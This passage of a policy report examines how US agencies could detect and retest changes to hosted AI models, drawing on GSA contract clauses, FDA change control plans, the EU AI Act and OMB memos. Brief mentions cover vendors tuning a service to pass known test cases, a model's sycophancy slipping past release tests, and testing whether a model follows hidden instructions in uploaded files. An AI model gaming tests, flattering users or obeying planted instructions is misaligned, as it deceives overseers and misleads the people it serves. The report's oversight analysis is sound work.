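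This causes little trouble when the model maker gives plenty of notice. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5. A contractor that used Anthropic's API would have had until October 7 to tell the agency, which would still have had 54 days before the shutdown. GitHub gave 32 days' notice when it dropped the same model from Copilot. A contractor that used all five business days would have left its customer 25 days, less than the notice period the clause sets for a major version.

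The five days may never start for a contractor that uses Claude through a cloud platform. Anthropic leaves cloud platform customers to look up retirement dates, so the contractor may not "receive" a notice.

Resellers know even less about other changes to a model than about its retirement. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement told GSA that contractors building on another company's model often learn of changes only from that company's release notes, and have no leverage to demand advance warning. If the model maker doesn't announce a change, the contractor has no notice to pass on to the agency.

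Contractors must include the clause in contracts with subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor a model handling government data. They can show compliance through those contracts, signed statements from subcontractors and records of their own checks. But the Coalition says the major model companies offer standard terms that customers can't negotiate, and don't sign such statements for individual contracts. The Coalition's best suggestion is for GSA to negotiate terms with the leading model makers itself and give contractors a list of approved ones. GSA already negotiates prices with Anthropic, and it could ask for notice of model changes at the same time.

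The clause may apply differently to defense orders. The Business Software Alliance points to a provision of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 that will limit which clauses the Pentagon can require in subcontracts for commercial products. The limit takes effect once the Pentagon publishes a list of permitted clauses. If the GSA clause is not on that list, a supplier could have to help a contractor provide the notices it owes a civilian agency, but not have to do the same for a military customer under the same GSA contract.

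### Contractors' objections

The main complaint about the June draft was that AI services change constantly. The Association for Competitive Technology wrote that engineers may update each of a modern system's many parts several times a day, and that automated tools adjust the system even more often. A contractor might have to collect hundreds or thousands of changes. It could not safely leave out those that seem trivial, because companies have caused failures by mistyping a routine command or rewording a message to users.

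That last point also supports the other side. If a reworded message can break a system, customers have good reason to want notice of small changes. But notice of every change would make the important ones hard to spot, and notice of only harmful changes depends on someone detecting the harm. GSA's seven-day duty covers only harmful changes, so contractors don't have to report every change, but the prompt edit goes unreported.

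The Business Software Alliance objected in particular to the advance notice. It argued that notifying individual contracting officers in writing 30 days before a change would be unmanageable for a product with customers worldwide. Like FedRAMP, it also warned that the requirement could lead to separate government versions and delay security fixes. An exception for emergency patches would address the delays.

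The group also asked GSA to let vendors give notice through ordinary release notes. This could work for agencies too, if software could search the notes and the notes described specific changes, including edits to prompts and filters, rather than just "general improvements".

Contractors objected that the June draft let the government keep its test methods and data secret unless it used the results to terminate a contract. The Association for Competitive Technology warned that companies would charge more to cover the risk of failing a test they had never seen, and that small firms would find this hardest. The Business Software Alliance added that the draft set no limits on how often or how much agencies could test.

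The Association acknowledges that secrecy helps, because a vendor that knows the exact test cases can tune its product to pass them. It proposes that the government describe in the contract what it will test, without disclosing the cases. This seems a fair compromise for the benefits agency. For example, the agency could tell the vendor that every denial letter must state the correct appeal deadline, which the vendor should already know.

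Other objections concerned the clause as a whole. The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026) asked for a phased start and said the duties to pass terms down were unworkable for companies that only publish open-weight models. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule.

### Civil-society groups and a procurement scholar

Outside industry, much of the concern was about what officials might test models for. The drafts required models to follow "unbiased AI principles", including a ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. GSA removed most of this language from the October version, which instead asks contractors to make reasonable efforts toward factual accuracy. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that Jessica Tillipman, who directs government procurement law studies at George Washington University, welcomed the removal. She considered the requirement unworkable both technically and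 contractually.

The clause still lets the government test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's legal director, supported testing for bias but said the phrase could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the final version a significant improvement but thought it left some room for an official to pressure a vendor for political reasons.

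The concern is reasonable. The rights to test a model secretly and suspend its use at any time let the benefits agency act quickly when letters omit deadlines, but they would also let an official drop a model over its political answers with little explanation. An agency could guard against this by recording its reasons and keeping the letters that failed its tests.

### Notices and the authorization

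None of these terms reopens an authorization. The contractor makes these promises to the government as a buyer, and the government has a buyer's remedies, such as suspending use or ending the contract. In the June draft, the seven-day notice went to the contracting officer, who may work in a different office from the authorizing official and may not know what risk that official accepted.

The June draft came closest to linking vendor notices to reauthorization. It required advance notice when a service's FedRAMP status changed, but did not specify what the agency should do next. Federal policy often requires no action after a notice about performance, because reauthorization depends on security and privacy risk.

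The authorizing official can supply the link when signing, such as through a condition that the contracting officer forward every contractor notice within one working day. Staff would then rerun the regression test after each notice and stop using the assistant for denial letters until they had the results. The official should also set a fixed testing schedule, because the prompt edit in the hypothetical would not have triggered a notice.

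## Approving changes in advance: medical devices and the EU AI Act

An official can also use the conditions on an authorization to approve some changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices, and the European Union's AI Act contains a similar rule.

FDA judges a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same in use, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. A maker that later changes the device generally has to apply again. This approach suits an artificial hip better than software that its maker retrains every year. In 2019 FDA proposed a remedy, the predetermined change control plan. The maker submits the plan with the device, listing future changes it may make without a new application. Congress wrote the idea into law in December 2022, as section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug,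 and Cosmetic Act.

### What a plan contains

The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), asks for three parts:

- a description of the planned modifications;
- a protocol for developing, validating and introducing them;
- an assessment of their impact, including the risks they bring.

The law limits what a plan can do. For devices that need full premarket approval, FDA may approve a plan only if the device is safe and effective without the changes, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. A maker therefore can't get approval for an unsafe or ineffective device by promising to improve it. Makers of lower-risk devices usually show that a new product is equivalent to one already on the market. They must compare the new product with the version of the older one that FDA reviewed, not a version changed under a plan,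 according to the official text on GovInfo. Otherwise, a series of small losses could lower the standard for the next product.

A change outside the plan requires a new application only if it alters the device's intended use in a major way or could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The maker first judges whether a change meets this test, as the vendor does under FedRAMP's rules. But a device maker that skips a required application breaks federal law.

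### UpDoc's insulin assistant

UpDoc is a phone app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. A doctor sets the starting dose, the blood sugar target and the rules for adjusting the dose. Patients report readings, meals and symptoms by typing or talking, and the software calculates the next dose from the doctor's rules. FDA (2025) cleared the app and its plan on December 23, after software, security and usability tests but no clinical trial.

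FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* announces six categories of permitted change but lists only five. The company's own summary also has five, with limits on most of them:

| Permitted change | Example in FDA's summary | Limit in the company's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings and clinical definitions | How many blood sugar readings the software averages | No change to the logic of clinical decisions |
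| Insulin products | A newly approved formulation | Formulations and their configuration tables |
| Dosing features | Adjusting doses for carbohydrates in a meal | Only within the dosing logic FDA cleared |
| Interface | Instructions in Spanish or Mandarin | No change to the steps of safety-critical tasks |
| Ways of entering data | Readings from Apple's health software | Same types and quality of data |

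Under the acceptance criteria, every automated test must pass, and the same inputs must always produce the same dose. Data from another device must match what the patient would have typed, with no unit conversion errors. The company must also tell users about each change through summaries in the app and updated instructions.

UpDoc can meet such criteria because a dose is either right or wrong. A benefits letter could be worded in many equally good ways, but it has only one correct appeal deadline, which software could check just as strictly.

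None of the five categories covers a new language model, and it isn't entirely clear whether the cleared device uses one. In June 2026 the company announced the first cleared device with patient-facing language models, according to the law firm McGuireWoods, but the trade publication MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA applications, reports in its post *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) that the public FDA record lists no model, version or prompt. Earlier news coverage had named GPT-4 and Google models.

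If UpDoc uses a language model, its design limits the harm a replacement model could do. The new model might record a reading of 180 as 80, which could be dangerous, but it couldn't invent a dosing rule. The benefits agency would get similar protection by having ordinary software insert the appeal deadlines.

### A plan in use

Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, analyzes chest scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a serious lung disease. Its plan is much broader than UpDoc's. IMVARIA may change the model's architecture, add training data and give the model extra information about the patient. Each new version must be non-inferior to the one before, according to the FDA documents that Innolitics republishes.

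Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) tested the first update in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*. This update, version 2, adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. One of the researchers is IMVARIA's chief executive. The researchers write that the plan came with the device's original authorization, but FDA's documents show that the agency cleared the plan later, in November 2025.

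They ran both versions on the same 300 patients:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| IPF patients correctly flagged | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| Other patients correctly not flagged | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |

The protocol allowed a loss of up to 10 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the first row ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1, so version 2 passed easily. The versions disagreed on about ten patients. Because the answer is yes or no, one version was right for each of those patients. The totals imply that version 2 corrected eight errors and made two new ones.

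The margin looks generous, since a loss of 10 points would mean missing about eight more of the 83 IPF patients, and version 1 already missed 49. Several smaller losses could also add up if the company compares each version only with its predecessor. Fixed minimums limit the total loss, because every version must flag more than 30% of IPF patients and correctly clear more than 80% of the others.

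The test also had known weaknesses. The patient data dated from 2005 to 2018, and FDA had warned in its *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve* that the results might not hold for modern scanners. The agency had also disagreed with the original study's definition of success and ordered another study after the device went on sale. Version 2 was tested on the same scans and passed. A plan that reuses the original test can repeat the test's flaws for every later version.

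Fibresolve's plan is nevertheless a more useful example for agencies than UpDoc's, because it relies less on the list of changes and more on the test. The category "model architecture modification" could cover a switch to a very different model. FDA could accept such a broad category because the device still answers the same yes-or-no question, and the patient's final diagnosis shows whether the answer was right.

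### How many devices have plans

Few makers of AI medical devices use predetermined change control plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices that FDA authorized from 2023 through 2025, or 5.4%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices, or 16.7%. The two studies apparently counted different sets of devices.

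Dabek's team also checked what the public can learn about each plan. Their results, as reported by Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, were:

| Element | Share of plans with this element reported |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Protocol for making them | 83% |
| How the maker will notify users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

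More than a quarter of the plans therefore lacked a complete public description. These figures measure disclosure, so a plan with a poor public summary may still be sound. Where makers described how they would notify users, 70% relied at least partly on labels or instructions and only 30% planned to contact users directly. A doctor who doesn't reread the instructions could easily miss a change.

Dabek and colleagues called the low uptake a possible "missed opportunity" but did not identify its cause. Makers may have little use for plans because, according to *AEGIS*, they generally lock their models after authorization. They may also find it hard to specify their next change when they apply.

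### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk AI systems. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, though an assistant that only drafts letters may not count as high-risk. The provider of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification".

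Under Article 3(23), as the EU adopted it in 2024, a change to a system already on the market or in use is substantial if it meets both of these conditions:

- The provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment.
- It affects the system's compliance with the act's requirements for high-risk systems, or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

Article 43(4) adds an explicit exception for systems that continue to learn in use. Changes to these systems are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation. A hosted model that the vendor replaces every few months doesn't learn in this sense, but its provider could still argue that the replacement was planned and therefore doesn't meet the first condition for a substantial modification in Article 3(23).

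*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the act does not specify how detailed the advance description must be. A provider might write "we will upgrade to newer models", or it might name the next model and the tests it must pass. The first description would make the exception almost unlimited.

The EU trigger fits the case of the missing appeal deadlines better than the US one does. The act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, so an unplanned update that made a system much less accurate could require a new assessment even if every security control still worked. But the provider of a benefits system carries out the assessment itself, and no outside body has to review its list of planned changes the way FDA reviews a device maker's.

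### Why a hosted model is harder

IMVARIA controls its model, uses it for one diagnosis and can name the next change. A benefits agency with a hosted model is in a different position:

| | Fibresolve | Benefits assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the model? | The company that holds the authorization | The vendor or its supplier |
| What is the output? | Yes or no | A letter, or whatever staff ask for in a chat window |
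| Who can name the next change? | The company | The vendor, or nobody if the change is an accident |
| When does testing take place? | Before release | Possibly after the change |

The agency can't write a useful list of changes that another company will make. It could ask the vendor for one, but the vendor may not know what it will release in six months. Under FDA's approach, a plan also doesn't permit new uses or "unrestricted model replacement", according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*.

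Device makers have the same problem when they build on someone else's language model. A third-party model can affect what a device refuses to do and how it formats its output (Hall Render, *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight*, 2026). In August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, after advisory committee meetings in 2024 and 2025 (Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper*, 2026). The agency asked how makers should detect and evaluate changes to third-party models (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

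FDA stresses that its paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is not guidance, changes no policy and doesn't settle whether the ideas in it would need new legal authority. The agency collected comments until October 19.

The FDA discussion paper's most useful idea for other agencies is to repeat the original tests after a change. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a maker would test the modified device for the same capabilities FDA first assessed, possibly under a predetermined plan. The tests would cover the finished product as configured for users, "not the foundation model standing alone", so they could catch problems caused by a prompt edit as well as by a new model.

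FDA also suggested a voluntary master file, in which a model developer would confidentially give the agency information that device makers could cite. The file could include the developer's commitments to announce updates. It would not authorize the model for any use, and each device maker would still have to prove its product safe and effective, as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports. A similar file at GSA could save contractors from each seeking the same commitments. But FDA acknowledges in its paper that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" such information.

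Another question in the paper is whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This would be risky for agencies that, as GAO found, don't always read the reports they already receive.

### Approving tests instead of changes

A consultant from Innolitics proposed a version of this approach at an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024. The consultant called a change control plan a way of "getting your tests pre-approved" and suggested comparing a device's outputs with synthetic test data every night. In a document published a month earlier, the consultant had asked FDA whether nightly reruns were enough to catch a cloud vendor changing its model without notice. Innolitics sells this kind of testing, and FDA has not adopted the proposal.

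The following plan extends the idea to the benefits agency. It is an inference from the device rules, not an existing federal procedure.

| Part of the plan | What the authorizing official approves |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Any change to the model, prompt, filters or serving software, as long as the assistant keeps the same task, tools and access to data, and no new company receives the data |
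| Protocol | The 1,000-case regression test, with limits fixed in advance, within five working days of a notice or alarm; staff always compare with the approval-day results |
| Impact assessment | Who could be harmed if the test misses a problem, and which safeguards would limit the harm |
| Response to a failure | Templates for the affected letters until the official decides what to do |
| Expiry | After one year or three model changes, whichever comes first |

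Suppose the vendor replaces Version 4 with Version 5. If Version 5 stays within every limit, staff file the results and the official doesn't have to sign again. If its letters leave out appeal deadlines, it fails, and the official has to make a decision. If it passes every test but can also edit case records, the change is still outside the plan, because the tests cover only letters.

UpDoc must meet its criteria before it releases a change. The agency can do the same with model updates if it uses a pinned version and chooses when to switch. If its staff work in a chat window, it may learn of a change only from an alarm the next day. Testing would then take five more working days, so the agency could send about 1,200 letters before it had the results. The official should either accept that risk explicitly or require templates for denial letters until the test is finished.

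### The case for and against

The main advantage of advance approval is that the official sets the limits before anyone is tempted to excuse a few missing deadlines because the new model is faster and cheaper. The official also spends less time on harmless updates. And the plan makes a failed letter test a reason to reopen the decision, which federal policy doesn't do by itself.

The main objection to advance approval is that the official accepts the risk of a model that may not exist yet, based on tests designed for an older one. A benefits test could miss a new kind of failure, as OpenAI's release tests missed sycophancy, and staff might read the letters less closely once a model has formally passed. Monthly checks of real letters would reduce this danger, and an expiry date would force someone to review the tests.

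How much these objections matter depends on how much of the work the tests cover. Ten categories of letters can cover most of what a drafting assistant does. But HHS gave OpenAI's models to all its staff, who might use them for tasks as different as summarizing a study and writing a spreadsheet formula. No set of 1,000 cases could represent all of that work. A department with such varied uses could approve model changes in advance for a few well-tested ones, such as benefits letters, but would need a separate decision for any other use where a mistake could seriously harm someone.

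## Which agencies must retest, and who could do it

A plan like this works only if someone runs the 1,000 cases whenever the vendor changes the model. Federal policy already requires agencies to monitor some AI systems for such changes, regardless of what their authorizing officials decide about security, but it mostly leaves agencies to find the testers themselves.

### High-impact AI

The main rules come from OMB's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). They apply to high-impact AI, whose output is "a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, safety or access to critical government services. A system can be high-impact even if a human oversees the decision. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if it is a principal basis for ruling on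 claims for critical federal benefits, and an agency that disagrees must give its chief AI officer its reasons in writing.

The benefits assistant is a borderline case, but the stronger argument seems to be that the agency acts on its output. Sending a denial letter is an action with legal effect, and if staff send the assistant's drafts almost unchanged, the assistant largely determines whether a claimant learns of the appeal deadline. The agency could argue that nobody bases a decision on the output, because the assistant drafts letters after a caseworker has decided the claim.

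Before using a high-impact system, an agency must test it and complete an impact assessment. If the agency has no access to the model, it can query the service and study the answers, or send test data to the vendor and get the results. Someone at the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. OMB encourages agencies to choose an official who is accountable for the program's results. It keeps this process separate from the ATO, so the benefits agency might need two signatures, one from the authorizing official for the system's security and one from the head of the benefits program for the letters.

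Once the system is in use, the agency must keep testing it and have people review it periodically, where feasible. OMB requires monitoring that can detect "changes to an AI system after deployment" and changes in its data or context of use. The requirement covers both a vendor's update and a new eligibility rule.

In the impact assessment, the agency must also explain how it will reassess the system after a "significant modification". OMB defines this as an update that alters the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. The definition mentions performance and applies regardless of who made the change or whether it affects security. A prompt edit that removed the deadline from a quarter of denial letters would qualify, even if FedRAMP's rules didn't require the vendor to report it. However, OMB sets no deadline for retesting and no minimum number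 of cases, so one agency might retest within five days and another within six months.

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to put these practices in place, and must stop any high-impact use that does not comply. Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer approves them. The officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would increase the overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it every year, and reconsider it if the conditions of use change significantly.

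### Compliance in April 2026

For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies about the deadline. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that did not meet the requirements. Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams, and ended four others. Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security and HHS had not posted updated inventories.

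Agencies' statements did not always match their records. A NASA spokesperson said the agency's one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but NASA's inventory showed that staff were still developing the monitoring procedures and had not completed the independent review.

Some agencies reclassified systems. The Department of Energy, for example, had listed Microsoft's Copilot and Copilot Studio at Oak Ridge National Laboratory as high-impact but no longer does. The change may be correct, because a general office assistant's output is rarely a principal basis for decisions about people's rights. But it also means a new model inside Copilot no longer triggers OMB's monitoring rules there, unless the department identifies a particular use as high-impact.

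FedScoop found few waivers. In one, the Department of Energy waived the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department had classified the tool as not high-impact, so it presumably did not need a waiver. Waivers may be rare because reclassifying a system is easier.

### Rules on changes after purchase

Two more OMB memoranda deal with contracts. *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* (2025) applies to contracts from solicitations issued since September 30, 2025, and to older contracts renewed or extended since then. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and politically neutral.

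| What the contract should provide after purchase | Memo | Strength of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Regular testing by the agency, with the access and time it needs | M-25-22 | Agencies must include it |
| Performance standards a new version must meet before release, or a rollback if it fails them | M-25-22 | OMB encourages it |
| Notice before the vendor adds new features or components | M-25-22 | Agencies should consider it |
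| Updated disclosures when the vendor adds new components | M-26-04 | Agencies should consider it |

The mandatory term is useful, but it does not require a test whenever the vendor makes a change. OMB suggests testing every quarter or twice a year. If the benefits agency tested quarterly and the vendor made its harmful prompt edit the day after a test, about 1,100 more claimants than usual would receive a faulty letter before the next test. The optional terms would protect the agency better, particularly the rollback term, which goes further than the successor-access term in GSA's clause.

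OMB requires agencies to use their own data for independent tests. The data should resemble real work and stay hidden from the vendor. Agencies may instead let the vendor do the testing if they supervise it closely and get enough detail to verify the results.

Hickok (2026) criticized M-26-04 for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. OMB tells agencies to amend those contracts where practicable, and at the latest before exercising an option to extend them. An agency early in a long contract could wait years to amend it, and the memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

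### Continuous authorization at the Defense Department

The Defense Department can authorize frequent changes without reviewing each one separately. Under a continuous authorization to operate, the authorizing official approves a team's process for building, testing and monitoring software, and the team can then release new versions on its own.

The team must show DoD that it can monitor continuously and carry out active cyber defense, which means responding to attacks as they happen. Under the department's 2022 memorandum on the subject, the team must also follow an approved design for DevSecOps, in which teams build security checks into every stage of writing and releasing software. In July 2025 the department was still working out what AI systems would have to do to qualify.

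This approach suits a team that controls its own releases. Such a team could test a new model, deploy it, and restore the old one if something went wrong. The approach works poorly for a hosted model, because many of the vendor's changes reach users without going through the team's process, even if the team pins its model version.

The department's 2025 guide treats monitoring a model's performance as essential. Monitoring should reveal departures from expected behavior and attempts to influence the output by flooding the system with junk data. An authorizing official may accept the risk of not monitoring a system but must document and justify the decision. The guide also tells teams to retest a model after they fix security flaws in the machines and software around it, in case the fixes affected the model. Hosted services need the same precaution, as Anthropic's serving faults in 2025 showed.

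*Outpaced*, a report by Carroll (2026) for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that authorization is already far too slow. It quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died because critical software fixes were waiting for approval. Carroll found no benchmarks for approval times in public or internal government sources, so the size of the delay is uncertain. Even so, anyone who proposes more testing has to consider the harm that delays can cause.

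Carroll makes five recommendations:

- Publish the most important security controls and which officials can authorize what, without naming individuals.
- Put authorization documents into a standard machine-readable format.
- Pay for automated AI "red teams" that attack each system continuously, instead of working through the less important controls as a checklist.
- Experiment with AI agents that find and reuse other offices' assessments, starting with low-risk systems.
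- Presume that an authorization from one military or intelligence office is good enough for the others, with exceptions for high-risk missions, and give contractors financial reasons to fix flaws.

Continuous red-teaming is the closest fit for a model that changes, because testing would not depend on a notice or an annual review. As proposed, though, the red teams would look for ways to attack the system, not for errors such as a missing appeal deadline. An agency could use the same tools to run its own cases.

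The presumption that one office's approval is good enough for another is harder to apply to a model's behavior. Carroll notes that an authorization covers people and processes as well as technology, so the same software currently needs a separate authorization for each mission. Separate authorizations make sense for a language model because an update can improve its performance on one task while harming it on another.

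### The agency as tester

The benefits agency knows what a correct letter must contain, and it can test the assistant with its own settings and documents. It also bears the consequences of a mistake, so it has a reason to test carefully. In the hypothetical regression test, staff spent under 20 hours testing each update once they had written the cases.

Agencies may struggle to find those hours. FedScoop reported in 2025 that agencies varied in how thoroughly they classified AI uses and followed the risk rules. The Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency cited funding and staffing pressures that went beyond its AI work. A small office may have nobody who can write 1,000 cases and no second person to review the results independently.

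An agency can also be too lenient with a tool it likes. If the assistant has cleared a backlog, the head of the benefits program may be reluctant to accept that it is getting deadlines wrong. Setting the margin in advance helps, and so does the independent reviewer that OMB requires for high-impact uses.

### A shared federal tester

A central body could hire specialists that small agencies could not afford, and test each update once for all agencies. Two existing programs could do part of this work.

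GSA launched USAi in August 2025 as a free platform where agencies can try models from several companies. Agencies could conveniently use it to compare an old and a new model on the same cases. But an agency that compares models before buying one still has to retest the model it chose after each update. A model may also behave differently on USAi than in the vendor's own product, which has its own prompts and filters. GSA also negotiates the discounts that encourage agencies to buy these products, which makes it a less independent tester.

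The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, evaluates the models themselves. In June 2025 the Commerce Department told the center's staff to concentrate on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In September 2025 the center published a comparison of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. NIST's July 2026 program for testing models on hidden data is closer to what a benefits agency needs, if outside experts contribute cases about government work.

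The government can also see some models before their release, but this access seems to be for new models. President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026) on June 2. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the order set up a voluntary process for "models under development". Developers can ask whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", which the director of the National Security Agency decides. They can also give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* quotes a passage in which the order disclaims any mandatory licensing of "new AI models".

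A retrained version of a released model might count as a model under development until the new version is released, but a prompt edit or a fault in the serving software almost certainly would not. The detailed framework might settle the question, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalized it in August without publishing it.

Even if the framework covers updates, it would not help the benefits agency much. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, describes it as a test of hacking ability.

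### The vendor as tester

The vendor can test a change before any customer sees it, and it alone knows exactly what it changed. It can run thousands of cases cheaply and cancel a release that fails. But it profits from releasing new models and loses business if it reports that they have gotten worse.

Outsiders often can't check a vendor's results. A main finding of a 2026 survey of 111 national security experts, reported by Cybersecurity Dive, was that the government can't verify what leading AI companies say about their models. The experts also worried that government dependence on industry expertise could let companies shape their own regulation. A shared tester that borrowed its staff and methods from the vendors would have the same problem.

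The benefits agency could give the vendor 500 of its cases to run before every update, including prompt edits, and keep the other 500 secret for its own tests. If a new version did much better on the shared cases than on the secret ones, the agency would have reason to suspect that the vendor had tuned the service to pass.

### Hypothetical: 20 agencies and five services

Suppose 20 agencies use the same five AI services, and each service has six updates a year that need testing. A full test takes an agency 20 hours. If every agency tests separately, the total is:

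20 agencies × 5 services × 6 updates × 20 hours = 12,000 hours a year

That is 600 hours for each agency, or about a third of one employee's working year. Now suppose a central team spends 100 hours on each update, and each agency adds a five-hour test of its most important tasks:

(30 updates × 100 hours) + (20 agencies × 30 updates × 5 hours) = 6,000 hours a year

| | Every agency tests separately | Central test plus short local tests |
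|---|---|---|
| Central team | 0 hours | 3,000 hours |
| Each agency | 600 hours | 150 hours |
| Total | 12,000 hours | 6,000 hours |

Sharing the work would halve the total hours if each local test took five hours. If each took 15, sharing would save no time. Even with five-hour local tests, sharing saves time only if at least seven agencies take part.

Five hours is plausible for the benefits agency. In the regression test, the two versions differed on 27 of the 100 deadline cases. Reading both letters for each of those cases would take about four and a half hours at five minutes a letter.

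The agency can't skip the local test, because a central team that looked only at the overall score would have approved the new version for all 20 agencies. The team could spend its 100 hours on problems that most customers share, such as whether the model follows hidden instructions in an uploaded file. It could also run the daily change-detection test on each service and alert every agency when the test detects a change.

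If a central test misses a serious fault, 20 agencies may accept the same bad update in the same week, each assuming that the specialists had checked it. Auditors found the same assumption among officials who relied on existing cloud authorizations. To guard against this, the central team could publish each result with a list of what it did not test. The benefits agency would then see that appeal deadlines had not been tested.
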